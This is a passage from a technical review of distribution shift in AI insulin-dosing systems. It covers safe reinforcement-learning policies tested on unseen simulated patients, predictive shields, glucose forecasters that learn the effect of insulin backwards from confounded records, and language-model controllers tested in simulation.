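The older scores remain in use in 2026, with refinements. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 of them on 655 images that were mislabelled in a standard image collection and belonged to none of its 1,000 classes. Versions of the Mahalanobis score did best for six of eight standard classifiers, usually with the features scaled to length one. The best combination of classifier and score still missed 64% of the images, and no method they tried, including models that compare images with text, missed fewer than 51%. The way these images were selected made them hard, since human labellers had already mislabelled them.

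More accurate classifiers are not always better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network, each trained differently. As accuracy on familiar images rose, average detection first improved and then got worse. Results on brain signals are modest so far. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of up to 0.7 for unfamiliar imagined movements.

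### What to do when an alarm sounds

A system can abstain by withholding its output. A speech decoder that abstains stays silent until the signal recovers, which is frustrating but usually safe. An insulin controller has no such neutral option, because giving no insulin is also a dosing decision and glucose will rise.

Such a controller needs a simpler, safer fallback that takes over after an alarm, such as a preset basal rate. After a false alarm, the fallback controls glucose less well than the main controller would have. If each of the 2.9 false alarms a day triggers an hour of fallback, the patient spends 12% of the time on it unnecessarily. The fallback also has to be safe in the situation that set off the alarm, and a basal rate that suits a quiet night can be too high after hard exercise. Kwon and colleagues' predictive shielding intervenes more selectively by checking each proposed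 action against a glucose forecast.

Recalibration suits lasting drift. It needs fresh data, often with known answers, which take the user time to produce. If a temporary fault triggered the alarm, recalibrating on data recorded during the fault fits the model to it. Frequent automatic recalibration can also hide a slow decline when the monitor's reference is updated along with the model, since each comparison then measures only the small change since the last update.

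Calling a person brings in knowledge that the model lacks, such as that the patient has a fever or a cable is loose. False alarms make this response unreliable faster than any other, because someone who has answered a hundred of them for each real one will start to ignore the alarm or turn it off. Bastian and colleagues point to the opposite risk, that a person who takes every minor fluctuation seriously may give unnecessary insulin.

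## Insulin-dosing policies trained on one simulated patient

An insulin-dosing policy trained on one patient may keep that patient safe but dose another badly. Kwon and colleagues measured this by training policies on one simulated patient and running them on nine others without further training. They also tested how much their predictive shield helps.

### Reward under a cost limit

Safe reinforcement learning maximises a policy's reward but adds a second running score, the cost, and puts a limit d on it:

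maximise E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ the action, R the reward and C the cost. The factor γ makes later steps count for less. A common way to solve this is to maximise reward minus λ times cost, and to raise λ whenever the cost goes over the limit. Training then brings the cost down, even if that lowers the reward.

In this simulator, the policy can recommend a bolus, a meal, both or neither every five minutes, while basal insulin stays fixed. The reward is mainly how much the recommendation reduces predicted risk over the next two hours, compared with doing nothing. The penalty rises as glucose leaves the target range.

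The E in both expressions is an average over the training environment. A policy that meets the limit therefore has an acceptable average cost for the patient it trained on, but it may exceed the limit for a patient with a different insulin sensitivity. Even the training patient can have some bad days as long as the average stays within the limit.

### One patient for training, nine for testing

The simulator belongs to the UVA/Padova family and covers type 1 diabetes with a pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. Each setting has children, adolescents and adults, which makes nine cohorts of ten virtual patients. Kwon and colleagues trained eight safe-learning algorithms on patient 01 of each cohort, using one-day episodes for 5 million steps, or about 48 simulated years. They then ran each policy for seven days on patients 02 to 10, whose insulin sensitivity and absorption rates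 differ from patient 01's.

Besides time in range they report a risk index, the average over all readings G of 10·f(G)², where

f(G) = 1.509 × ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381).

The index is zero near 112 mg/dL. Readings of 70 and 180 both score about 7.7, and readings of 50 and 250 both score about 22, so a reading 20 mg/dL below the 70 to 180 range counts as much as one 70 mg/dL above it.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient (%) | Time in range, unseen patients (%) | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
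|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3 | 75.2 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8 | 74.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Kwon and colleagues call the difference in performance between the training patient and the unseen patients the safety generalization gap. CPO (constrained policy optimization) lost 10.6 percentage points of time in range, or about two and a half hours a day, and the other competent algorithms lost between 8 and 13 points. Seven of the eight algorithms met the targets of more than 80% time in range and a risk index below 5 on the training patients, but none met either target on the unseen patients.

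The longer episodes probably do not explain the gap, since an appendix indicates that the training patients also had seven-day test runs. The policies also had some protection, because the simulator itself rejects any bolus when the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL, requires an hour between boluses, and allows at most eight a day.

PCPO is the only algorithm that did better on new patients than on its training patients, and the difference was slight. It kept its training patients in range only 37% of the time, and Kwon and colleagues class it as a training failure. Because it never learned to control glucose well, its results on new patients are evidence of neither robustness nor distribution shift. Including it in an average would make the gap between training and new patients look smaller than it is for policies that anyone might consider using.

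### Was patient 01 easier to control?

A weakness of the comparison is that some patients are harder to control than others, even for a policy trained on them. If patient 01 is easy to control, time in range will fall on patients 02 to 10 whether or not the policy generalises.

Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*. They trained a separate policy for each of 30 virtual patients from Simglucose, the library from which Kwon and colleagues adapted theirs, and tested each policy on its own patient. Time in range still varied from 76.7% to 99.1%. The three patients numbered 01 averaged 92.1%, and the other 27 averaged 85.7%. The difference is 6.4 points without any change of patient, compared with an average loss of about 10 points in the competent policies of Kwon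 and colleagues.

The 6.4 points cannot simply be subtracted from the safety generalization gap, because the two groups used different controllers and Kwon and colleagues altered the patients' physiology, for example by doubling the rate at which type 1 patients absorb carbohydrate. Zhao and colleagues also developed their method on adolescent 01, who accounts for much of the difference, while child 01 was slightly harder to control than the other children. Still, some of the gap may well come from differences in how hard the patients are to control. Training a separate policy on each of patients 02 to 10 and comparing it with the policy transferred from patient 01 would show how much.

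A single patient is also the narrowest possible training set. Kwon and colleagues did not train on several patients at once, so their results do not show how much of the gap would remain if they had. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative that varies the simulator during training and builds uncertainty about the real environment into the safety limit. Training from scratch on each real patient is not feasible, because Zhao and colleagues needed more than 4,000 one-day episodes per patient, which would take over a decade in real life and involve frequent treatment failures.

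### How the shield changes a dose

The shield leaves the trained policy alone and changes the probabilities with which it picks each action. What it does depends on current glucose:

- Below 60 mg/dL it pushes the policy towards rescue carbohydrate, such as 15 grams, and against any bolus. This step uses no forecast.
- Between 60 and 80 mg/dL it stops forecasting and leaves the choice to the policy. Kwon and colleagues found that small amounts of noise near the boundary made the shield overreact, with repeated and unnecessary rescue carbohydrate.
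- At 80 mg/dL or above it takes the policy's most probable bolus sizes, pairs each with every available meal size, and forecasts the glucose that would follow. It penalises a pair if the forecast falls below 80 at any point or rises above an upper threshold set somewhat under 180.

The shield adds a penalty β, a negative number, to the logarithm of a flagged dose's probability, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Kwon and colleagues used −5, −10 or −15, depending on the algorithm. If the policy gives a dangerous dose a probability of 0.9 and a safe one 0.1, a penalty of −5 multiplies the 0.9 by e⁻⁵, or 0.0067, and after rescaling the dangerous dose has a probability of 5.7%. With −10 it would be 0.04%. The shield therefore makes a flagged dose unlikely but never rules it out, and it makes forecasts only for the policy's most probable bolus sizes.

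The shield also penalises every bolus above the two lowest levels whenever glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL, regardless of the forecast. Kwon and colleagues do not test this rule and the forecasts separately, so the rule may account for some of the improvement they report.

### The safety theorem

The theorem concerns forecasts that are too high, because those are the ones that let a dangerous dose through. It calls a forecaster (ε, α)-reliable if, for any action,

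Pr(forecast − actual glucose ≤ ε throughout the horizon) ≥ 1 − α.

If the shield's threshold is the danger level plus ε, any action that passes the check keeps glucose at or above the danger level throughout the horizon with probability at least 1 − α.

If the danger level is 70 mg/dL and the error margin ε is 10, the threshold is 80. A dose passes only if its forecast never falls below 80. If the forecast is at most 10 too high, actual glucose never falls below 80 − 10 = 70. With α = 0.05, this holds at least 95% of the time. A dose with a forecast minimum of 83 would pass, and one with a minimum of 78 would be penalized, even though 78 is itself safe. The same argument with the signs reversed applies to high glucose.

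The proof is short, but its assumption is hard to meet, because the forecaster has to reach the 95% standard in each situation, not just on average. If 5% of all forecasts are more than 10 mg/dL too high and the shield passes half of all doses, as many as 10% of the permitted doses could rest on a bad forecast, since forecasts that are too high are especially likely to pass. Even if the forecaster does meet the standard in each situation, a 5% risk in each of the week's 84 two-hour windows would allow about four lows a week. The theorem also does not apply to flagged doses that the policy picks anyway, or to decisions made between 60 and 80 mg/dL, where the shield makes no forecast.

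Most importantly, the forecaster is also a learned model, so an unfamiliar patient who can make the policy fail can make the forecaster fail too. The guarantee then no longer holds, just when the policy needs correcting. Kwon and colleagues say that the guarantee is conditional on reliability, but they do not estimate α for the unseen patients.

### What the forecaster had already seen

The policies received no data from patients 02 to 10 in advance, but the forecaster did. It adds together several basic forecasts, using weights specific to each patient. It fits these weights by least squares to stretches of the patient's readings, doses and meals, along with the glucose that followed. The shield therefore needs some data from a new patient before it can personalise its forecasts. Until it has enough recent history to start a forecast, it relies on its fixed rules.

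The forecaster's original training data may also have included the test patients. The appendices describe 15 days of simulated data per cohort for training and another 5 days for evaluation. The split is by day, and nothing in the description excludes patients 02 to 10 from the training days. If they were included, the experiment shows that a forecaster trained on a patient's data can correct a policy that wasn't. This result is useful, but weaker than showing safety on an entirely new patient.

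The reported errors make it hard to know how reliable the forecasts were. In the main results, forecasts of up to two hours have a mean absolute error of 2.8 mg/dL and a root-mean-square error of 4.4 mg/dL. The margin of 10 mg/dL is roughly twice the root-mean-square error, so if the errors were Gaussian and centred on zero, about 1% of forecasts would be more than 10 mg/dL too high. But an appendix gives much larger mean absolute errors on a test set described as unseen, from 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 mg/dL for children with type 1. On the same assumption, between 16% and 40% of those forecasts would be more than 10 mg/dL too high. Kwon and colleagues do not explain the difference. Using personal weights instead of average weights for the patient's type of diabetes reduced the error by only 1% to 10%.

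The distribution of doses also shifts. A policy trained with CPO generated the forecaster's training data, but the shield used the forecaster to judge doses from seven other algorithms. A model can predict glucose accurately under one policy's doses without having learned what a different dose would do, and some glucose forecasters wrongly predict that insulin raises glucose.

### Where shielding helped

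Shielding still improved glucose control in most settings. The largest gains were in type 2 patients with a pump, where time in range rose by 14.2 percentage points to 93% for PPO-Lag and by 13.5 points to 95% for CPO. The average gain across all eight algorithms was 7.8 points in that setting, 4.5 in type 1 diabetes and 4.4 in type 2 without a pump.

In type 1 patients, the shield reduced time in range by 0.2 points for CUP and 0.1 for PCPO. It can only reweight what the policy proposes, so it helps little when the policy is poor. In type 2 patients without a pump, time in range rose by between 0.7 and 4.5 points for three algorithms, but the patients' glucose also became more variable. Kwon and colleagues suggest that rescue carbohydrate caused sharp rises in glucose that inflated the measure of variability, and they consider this an acceptable trade-off for fewer lows.

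I would expect some of the improvement to have nothing to do with unfamiliar patients.

Shielded CPO reached 95% in type 2 patients with a pump, higher than the 87% that unshielded CPO averaged on its own training patients across all settings. The shield may therefore improve dosing in general. Testing shielded CPO on the training patients would help separate this improvement from any correction for distribution shift, but Kwon and colleagues report no such test.

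### Why fixed rules sometimes made control worse

For comparison, Kwon and colleagues built a shield out of fixed rules like those in commercial pumps. It forces rescue carbohydrate below 70 mg/dL, blocks boluses when glucose is under 100 and falling, and forces a correction bolus above 250 if less than 2 units of earlier bolus insulin are still active. Its results for PPO-Lag in type 1 patients are typical:

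| Shield | Time in range (%) | Risk index | Low-glucose events (%) | High-glucose events (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 5.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| Fixed rules | 73.2 | 9.4 | 3.5 | 14.2 |
| Predictive | 85.8 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 2.4 |

The rules respond to the current glucose level, but insulin acts for hours. A forced correction dose can overshoot and cause low glucose, which triggers a forced meal that raises glucose again. Blocking insulin during a harmless fall has a similar effect, because glucose later rebounds with too little insulin to control it.

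The fixed rules, however, left fewer low-glucose events than the predictive shield in 21 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and diabetes setting. For CPO in type 1 patients, the rate was 1.8% with fixed rules and 5.5% with the predictive shield. The predictive shield scores better on the risk index because that index also counts high glucose. Someone who cared mainly about avoiding severe lows might reasonably prefer the cruder fixed rules.

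### What the testbed leaves out

Kwon and colleagues systematically test only one shift, a change of patient. Their simulator includes sensor noise, slow sensor drift and missing readings in both training and testing, so testing introduces no unfamiliar sensor behavior. It does not simulate illness. The policy also receives the time and size of the next scheduled meal, information that real patients often fail to provide. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts, and call for tests with noise and rare events.

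When simulated patients accepted only half of the recommendations, CPO with the shield kept their glucose in range 80.8% of the time, compared with 83.4% when they accepted all of them. These figures are somewhat optimistic because each comes from the penalty that gave the best time in range in that condition. Even so, with full acceptance, the shield improved CPO's time in range by only 3.5 percentage points in this experiment, compared with an average of 7.8 points over the three settings in the main results.

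Other recent controllers were tested under less shift than this. Zhao and colleagues tested each policy only on the patient it had trained on. Liu, Zhang and Zhou's controller, described in *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025), estimates the uncertainty of its forecast, which the predictive shield does not do, and rejects or reduces a dose when the risk is too high. It kept simulated adults' glucose in range 87.9% of the time. But a shift can make the uncertainty estimate too small, just as it can make conformal intervals too narrow.

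Deng, Arao and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation*, used real records instead of trial and error to build controllers for two people with type 1 diabetes. This approach, offline reinforcement learning, creates another distribution shift because a new policy may favour doses that are not in the records, and the effects of those doses cannot be determined from the data. Deng and colleagues use the usual remedy of keeping the policy close to the recorded doses.

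### Language models as insulin controllers

In *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, Sarkar (2026) trained two small language models to copy the insulin doses of a reinforcement-learning controller and explain them in words. Fixed rules check every dose separately. In simulated adults, the better model kept glucose in range 73.5% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the controller it had copied. Glucose fell below 40 or rose above 600 mg/dL in 1.6% of cases with the model and 2.8% with the original controller. The meals were unannounced, but Sarkar leaves sensor noise, missing data, illness and distribution shift to future work. Fluent explanations don't protect against errors under these conditions, because a model can explain a wrong dose as well as a right one.

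In a tougher test, *DiabAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, November 2026) gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated insulin pump in 212 three-day tasks that included illness, biased sensors and pumps that silently delivered too little insulin. The models made decisions once an hour and were not told about meals or other events. They were scored from 0 to 100 on a combination of time with glucose between 72 and 144 mg/dL, avoidance of low glucose, and glucose stability. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5 and OpenAPS, an open-source rule-based controller, scored 71.2. Four other language models scored between 66.3 and 70.6.

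Language-model controllers have now been tested on illness and device faults, though only in simulation. The main results compare controllers with one another under these disturbances, not with their own performance on undisturbed days, so they do not give a gap like the one Kwon and colleagues measured. Li and colleagues varied the context in two scenarios, and it made a large difference in both. In the scenario with a leaking infusion site, adding meal records and written reports of events raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 55 to 98.

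In one run, a nine-year-old girl's sensor read about 94 mg/dL when a fingerstick test measured 50. The language model gave carbohydrate, then accounted for the bias the next morning by checking again. Glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 3.5% of that run, compared with 11% under OpenAPS. In another run, an adolescent girl's infusion site leaked until only 15% of the insulin was getting through. The language model replaced the infusion set after about 13 hours, which fixed the problem. When the leak came back on the second and third days, the model did not replace the set again and kept ordering more insulin, 60 boluses in all. Glucose stayed within the target range for 11% of the three days, compared with 45% under OpenAPS.

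## Glucose forecasters that get the effect of insulin backwards

The predictive shield of Kwon and colleagues relies on forecasts of what a dose will do, but a forecaster can have a low average error and still predict that more insulin will raise glucose. Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, used records from clinical trials to test how well forecasters warn of hypoglycaemia, and a simulator to test how well they predict what would happen if the insulin plan changed.

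### Late warnings after a bolus

The records cover 643 people aged 2 to 79 in four trials of automated insulin delivery. Namazi and Shakeri kept 132 of these people for testing. Eight trained models, ranging from a linear model with three inputs to several neural networks, forecast glucose over the next hour. An episode of low glucose began with the first of three consecutive readings below 70 mg/dL. The system raised an alarm if any forecast value fell below a cutoff, which Namazi and Shakeri tuned on other patients to give about two false alarms per patient-day. An alarm counted as a warning only if it came at least 15 minutes before the episode.

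Recall, here the share of episodes with a timely warning, averaged 49.5% for episodes that began within 30 minutes after a bolus and 67.6% for all others. It was lower after a bolus in all 32 combinations of model and trial, although the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in only 19. The gap was widest in the two trials with children. Among children under six, the PatchMLP network, trained with a glucose-specific loss called Glimmer, gave timely warning of 22.9% of post-bolus episodes and 53.1% of the others.

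Most of the missing warnings came late. If warnings with only five minutes' notice are counted, the same network's recall in the same children rises to 88.7% after a bolus and 96.6% otherwise. But carbohydrate takes longer than five minutes to be absorbed, and insulin that the pump has already delivered can't be removed.

The crudest forecast, that glucose will stay where it is, has the same weakness even though it doesn't use insulin at all. In the youngest children, its recall is 17.9% after a bolus and 32.9% otherwise. This suggests that the late warnings aren't caused by modeling insulin's effect wrongly. Part of the difficulty may be that lows soon after a bolus are sudden, since people seldom take a bolus when glucose is visibly falling. If an episode starts ten minutes after a bolus, a timely warning also has to come before the bolus.

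The problem barely affects the usual accuracy figures. In the trial with the youngest children, 97% to 98% of one-hour forecasts fell in the acceptable zones of the Parkes error grid, a standard chart of the clinical risk of glucose errors. The trial's test records contain about 800,000 five-minute readings but only 424 post-bolus episodes. The hour before each episode contains 12 forecasts, so at most 5,088 forecasts, or 0.6% of the total, are relevant to these warnings. If their errors were twice the usual size, an overall root-mean-square error of 30 mg/dL would rise only to 30.3.

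Choosing the model with the lowest average error can lead to worse warnings. In the largest trial, the most accurate one-hour forecaster warned in time of 71.1% of post-bolus episodes. DLinear, a linear model that ignores insulin, had a larger average error but warned in time of 81.1%.

### Low readings that disappear when gaps are filled

Glucose records have gaps because sensors lose their connection or run out of battery. Developers usually fill these gaps before training a forecaster, most commonly by drawing a straight line between the readings on either side. If both readings are above 70 mg/dL, every point on the line is too, so the training data omits any episode of low glucose that began and ended within the gap.

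In *The Stationarity Bias*, Dolatpour Fathkouhi, Namazi and Shakeri (2026) measured this effect in simulated adults. They induced low glucose by overstating meal sizes to the controller by 20% to 30%, which made it give too much insulin. They then deleted the hour around each low and reconstructed it with different methods. True glucose in those hours averaged 83.2 mg/dL, but the straight line gave 108.7. The most accurate neural network, SAITS, gave 97.3, still 14 too high. Three of the eight networks made glucose too low, with larger overall errors than SAITS.

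Peaks after meals shrank in a similar way, from a true average of 177 mg/dL to 135 with the straight line and 141 with SAITS. When glucose was steady, however, the straight line was the best method. Its error on young children's records was 2.8 mg/dL, compared with 6.1 for SAITS. Because glucose is steady most of the time, the straight line will have an advantage in a test that deletes readings at random, even though it erases the episodes that matter most.

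A forecaster trained on such records would learn from lows that look milder than they were. Namazi and Shakeri also filled gaps with straight lines, but in three of the four trials they split the record at gaps longer than 30 minutes, so the problem is probably smaller in their data than the one-hour deletions suggest.

### How a controller's records reverse the effect of insulin

Namazi and Shakeri trained forecasters on simulated adults whose pumps ran a version of Control-IQ, a commercial controller. The forecasters received past glucose and the insulin plan for the next four hours, but no information about meals.

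When someone in this simulator eats a large meal, glucose rises and the controller responds with more insulin. The extra insulin makes glucose lower than it would otherwise have been, but it acts slowly, so glucose is still higher than on a day without the meal. The records therefore show a lot of insulin alongside high glucose after large meals, and little insulin alongside normal glucose on days without a large meal. A forecaster trained to minimise its error on these records will use a large insulin plan as a sign that glucose will be high.

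A small example shows the size of the error. Three afternoons have identical glucose histories, followed by no meal, a medium meal and a large meal. Without extra insulin, glucose would reach 120, 180 and 240 mg/dL. Each extra unit of insulin lowers glucose by 10 mg/dL, and the controller gives 0, 1 and 2 extra units, respectively.

| Afternoon | Glucose without extra insulin | Extra units given | Glucose recorded |
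|---|---|---|---|
| No meal | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Medium meal | 180 | 1 | 170 |
| Large meal | 240 | 2 | 220 |

The line through the recorded points is

glucose = 120 + 50 × units.

This forecaster fits all three afternoons perfectly, but it has insulin raising glucose by 50 mg/dL per unit when each unit lowers it by 10. A forecaster with the correct effect but no knowledge of the meals could do no better than predict 180 − 10 × units, which gives a root-mean-square error of 49 mg/dL on the same afternoons. Ordinary training would therefore select the forecaster with the wrong insulin effect.

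A dosing system that used the fitted line on the afternoon of the large meal would try to lower glucose by cutting the extra insulin from 2 units to 0. The forecast would be 120, but actual glucose would reach 240.

The simulator data follow this pattern. In the undisturbed records, insulin and later glucose were positively correlated, with r = 0.45 for basal insulin and 0.46 for boluses on a scale from −1 to 1. When Namazi and Shakeri changed the insulin themselves, the correlations were −0.93 and −0.90. Each additional unit of basal insulin went with 65.5 mg/dL more glucose in the records but lowered glucose by 11.5 mg/dL when they imposed the change. For boluses, the increase in the records was 7.5 mg/dL per unit and the decrease under imposed changes was 3.3 mg/dL. The misleading relation is therefore nearly six times as steep as the true one for basal insulin and a little over twice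 as steep for boluses, which may be why basal forecasts were worse. Namazi and Shakeri present this confounding as a likely explanation but do not claim it is the only cause.

### Testing forecasters with changed insulin plans

A simulator can run the same afternoon twice. Namazi and Shakeri took 80 four-hour episodes from 20 virtual adults whom the models had not trained on and reran each with a different insulin plan, keeping the person, history, meals and random noise the same. They multiplied basal insulin by factors from 0 to 4, or added up to three times the person's average bolus. The true effect of a change and the forecast effect are

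Δ_true = G_changed − G_original and

Δ_forecast = Ĝ_changed − Ĝ_original,

where G is simulated glucose and Ĝ the forecast. The simplest score is how often the two differences have the same sign.

| Forecaster | Right direction, basal change after 4 hours (%) | Right direction, bolus after 2 hours (%) | Right direction, bolus after 4 hours (%) | Chose the best bolus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMAX | 4.7 | 13.3 | 85.7 | 6.3 |
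| GRU | 9.5 | 33.7 | 76.2 | 8.8 |
| iTransformer | 6.1 | 18.3 | 47.8 | 11.3 |
| PatchMLP | 5.9 | 45.6 | 76.4 | 30.0 |
| AttenGluco | 5.5 | 33.1 | 61.7 | 13.8 |
| PatchMLP with Glimmer loss | 5.6 | 42.5 | 73.4 | 31.3 |

All six models got the direction of the effect of a basal insulin change wrong in more than 90% of cases. ARIMAX is a linear model with 99 coefficients and the others are neural networks, so using a simpler model did not prevent the error. DLinear is missing from the table because its forecast does not respond to insulin. It always predicted no effect, which gave it a lower root-mean-square error on the effect of basal changes (52 mg/dL) than the six models that used insulin (87 to 141 mg/dL).

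The models predict the effect of boluses much better at four hours than they do earlier. One hour after an added bolus, they had the right direction in only 8% to 25% of cases, and after two hours all six were still wrong more often than right. A plausible reason is that most boluses in the training data accompany meals. Glucose typically rises for an hour or two after a meal and then falls, and a model without meal data can only attribute the whole curve to the bolus. If so, the models get the direction right at four hours partly because the rise from the meal has ended by then.

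### Why a good bolus forecast can still lead to a poor dose

Namazi and Shakeri also used each forecaster to choose from nine basal plans or fourteen boluses. The best choice was the one with the lowest average risk index over four hours, the same index Kwon and colleagues used.

ARIMAX scored best on bolus direction at four hours but chose the best bolus in only 6.3% of episodes, slightly less often than random picking would. The choice depends on the whole four hours, and for at least the first two, ARIMAX mostly forecast that a bolus would raise glucose. It recommended adding no insulin in 67 of the 80 episodes. The two versions of PatchMLP scored best on direction at two hours and chose the best bolus more often than the other models, but still missed it about 70% of the time. A dosing system also needs the size of the effect, since a forecast with the right sign and the wrong size will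 still give the wrong dose.

The reversed effect of basal insulin caused the mistake in the three-afternoon example. The plan selected using ARIMAX stopped basal delivery altogether in 60 of the 80 episodes, including 36 of the 38 in which quadrupling it was the best option in the simulator. No model led to the best basal plan more than 11.3% of the time, about the rate expected from choosing at random among the nine options. Keeping Control-IQ's plan gave an average risk 3.0 above that of the best option, compared with 4.5 to 5.0 for following any of the forecasters.

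However, the benchmark for the best dose is questionable, because the largest dose option scored best in almost half the episodes for both basal insulin and boluses. Namazi and Shakeri suspect that scoring stops too early to penalize low glucose after the fourth hour. They repeated the comparison with basal insulin limited to twice the original rate, and every forecaster still did worse than the unchanged plan. The forecasters' errors about the direction of insulin's effect are stronger evidence than their dose choices, because those errors do not depend on how the doses are scored.

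### A shift caused by using the forecast

A forecaster trained on records learns

P(G | h, u),

the distribution of future glucose G given history h and an insulin plan u that the controller happened to choose. A dosing system needs

P(G | h, do(u)),

where do(u) means that someone imposes the plan, whatever the controller would have done. Dolatpour Fathkouhi, Lee and Shakeri (2026), in *Interventional Flow Matching*, use this notation, which comes from the theory of causal inference, to define the task for glucose forecasting.

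The first distribution gives accurate forecasts as long as the old controller keeps choosing the doses. Once the forecasts start to determine the doses, a large planned dose no longer indicates a large meal, and the same history and plan lead to different glucose levels than before. This change in P(y|x) happens because the system acts on its own forecasts, and it can happen even if the patient, sensor and pump stay the same.

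An input monitor may miss this error. In the three-afternoon example, the dosing system chose 0 units after an ordinary history, and the training data contain that combination, so no score computed from the history and the dose could mark it as unfamiliar. Checking for disagreement between models would not help much either, since six different models made the same mistake about basal insulin. Comparing each forecast with the glucose that followed would reveal the error, but only after the patient had received the wrong dose.

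Some of these shifts can be detected from the inputs. Four times the usual basal rate for four hours is a strange plan under any controller, and a monitor that scored plans as well as histories could flag it. Unusual combinations of meal and dose can also be detected when meals are among the inputs. *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* (Lee, Pop-Busui and colleagues, 2024), an earlier simulation study, included meals in the inputs to a recurrent neural network trained on virtual adults who took boluses in proportion to their meals. The network's four-hour error was 22.7 mg/dL for meal-dose pairs like those in training and 62.8 mg/dL for other pairs.

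### Other evidence for the reversal

Namazi and Shakeri tested only forecasts and single choices. Lee and colleagues connected forecasters to a working controller and tested it in ten virtual adults. After each meal, the controller compared 50 random insulin boluses and gave the one with the lowest forecast risk. On ordinary test data, the recurrent network had a lower error half an hour ahead than the forecaster from Loop, an open-source insulin system (11.6 against 18.5 mg/dL). But when the controller used the network, glucose stayed in range for a median of 77.1% of the time, compared with 86.2% with Loop's forecaster. Loop's forecaster calculates the effects of insulin and carbohydrate separately from known physiology, so it cannot confuse the two in this way.

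Real records can produce the same mistake. Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023), in *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, trained two similar networks on six weeks of data from one woman with type 1 diabetes. The networks' errors when forecasting half an hour ahead were almost equal, at 21.4 and 21.7 mg/dL, but the slightly more accurate network had learned that insulin raises glucose. The researchers then used a physiological model fitted to her data to replay five periods after meals, and let each network suggest correction doses. The network with the reversed effect never suggested one, while the other's suggestions raised median time in range from 60.9% to 80.7%. The confusion arose because meals and boluses occurred together, and no automatic controller was involved.

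Isaac and Patel (2026), in *SSMCGM-Stream*, report a milder version of this problem in a forecaster built from a much larger dataset, the records of 497 people with type 1 diabetes. When they simulated an extra insulin dose, forecast glucose first rose and then fell. They warn against reading this response as causal, because correction doses taken on their own were too uncommon to separate the effect of insulin from other influences on glucose.

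The true effect of a changed dose is known only in simulation, since nobody can repeat the same afternoon in the same person with a different dose. Namazi and Shakeri's simulator tests also cover only adults and a single controller. Records in which people ate the same meals but varied their doses more would make it easier to separate the effects of food and insulin, as would small random changes to doses in training. Namazi and Shakeri trained only on undisturbed records, so their results do not show how much such data would help.

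### Building the right direction into a forecaster

Training a forecaster for accuracy does little to teach it what insulin does, because recent glucose already predicts the near future well. *The Driver-Blindness Phenomenon* (Shakeri, 2025), a review, found that adding insulin and meal data typically reduces the error of 30-minute forecasts by only 5% to 10%. In one test it covers, by Zhu and colleagues, removing insulin, meals and exercise from the inputs made the forecasts slightly better. Developers who want a forecaster to get the direction of insulin's effect right therefore have to make that a separate requirement.

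Prendin and colleagues compared two networks that differed only in a fixed first step. In the network that worked, this step converted each insulin dose and meal into a curve of how much insulin or carbohydrate was still active, which separates the two effects in time. This separation may not be enough for data from an automatic controller, which continuously adjusts insulin in response to glucose.

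*Interventional Flow Matching* penalises wrong directions during training. If E is the forecaster's local response to a unit of insulin, the penalty is

max(0, ℓ − E) + max(0, E − u),

where the limits ℓ and u are both negative. The penalty is zero when insulin lowers glucose by a plausible amount and grows when the response is too strong, too weak or reversed. A similar term with positive limits applies to carbohydrate. In simulated adults, the penalty raised a score for correct direction from 0.48 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. The two-hour forecast error rose too, from 18.3 to about 24 mg/dL.

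Correcting the reversed effect will probably reduce accuracy somewhat, because the effect carried real information about unseen meals as long as the old controller was choosing the doses. It is less clear how much accuracy a forecaster must lose. Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues trained a recurrent network to rank treatments correctly. It scored 0.90 for direction with an error of only 13.1 mg/dL, although its response to carbohydrate was weaker. Their penalty uses the same limits for every patient, and they have not yet tested it on real records.

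## Neural-network insulin controllers in people: trials, sensor faults and surveillance

A neural network can dose insulin without learning how insulin affects glucose. Engineers run a dosing algorithm that people have already used in trials through a very large number of simulated situations, then train the network to give the same doses. The kind of confounding that Namazi and Shakeri found matters less here because the network predicts the algorithm's dose rather than the patient's future glucose.

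The main reason to train a network to copy model predictive control is to reduce computation. This control method repeats a search at every step, which is a heavy load for the small processor in an insulin pump. A trained network replaces the search with a fixed series of simple calculations.

### Two copies tested in people

The Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP) is a neural network that imitates a model predictive controller from the University of Virginia. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, report that it was trained on about 4.5 million simulated days of data. It computes a dose in 1.4 milliseconds, compared with 8.3 for the original controller.

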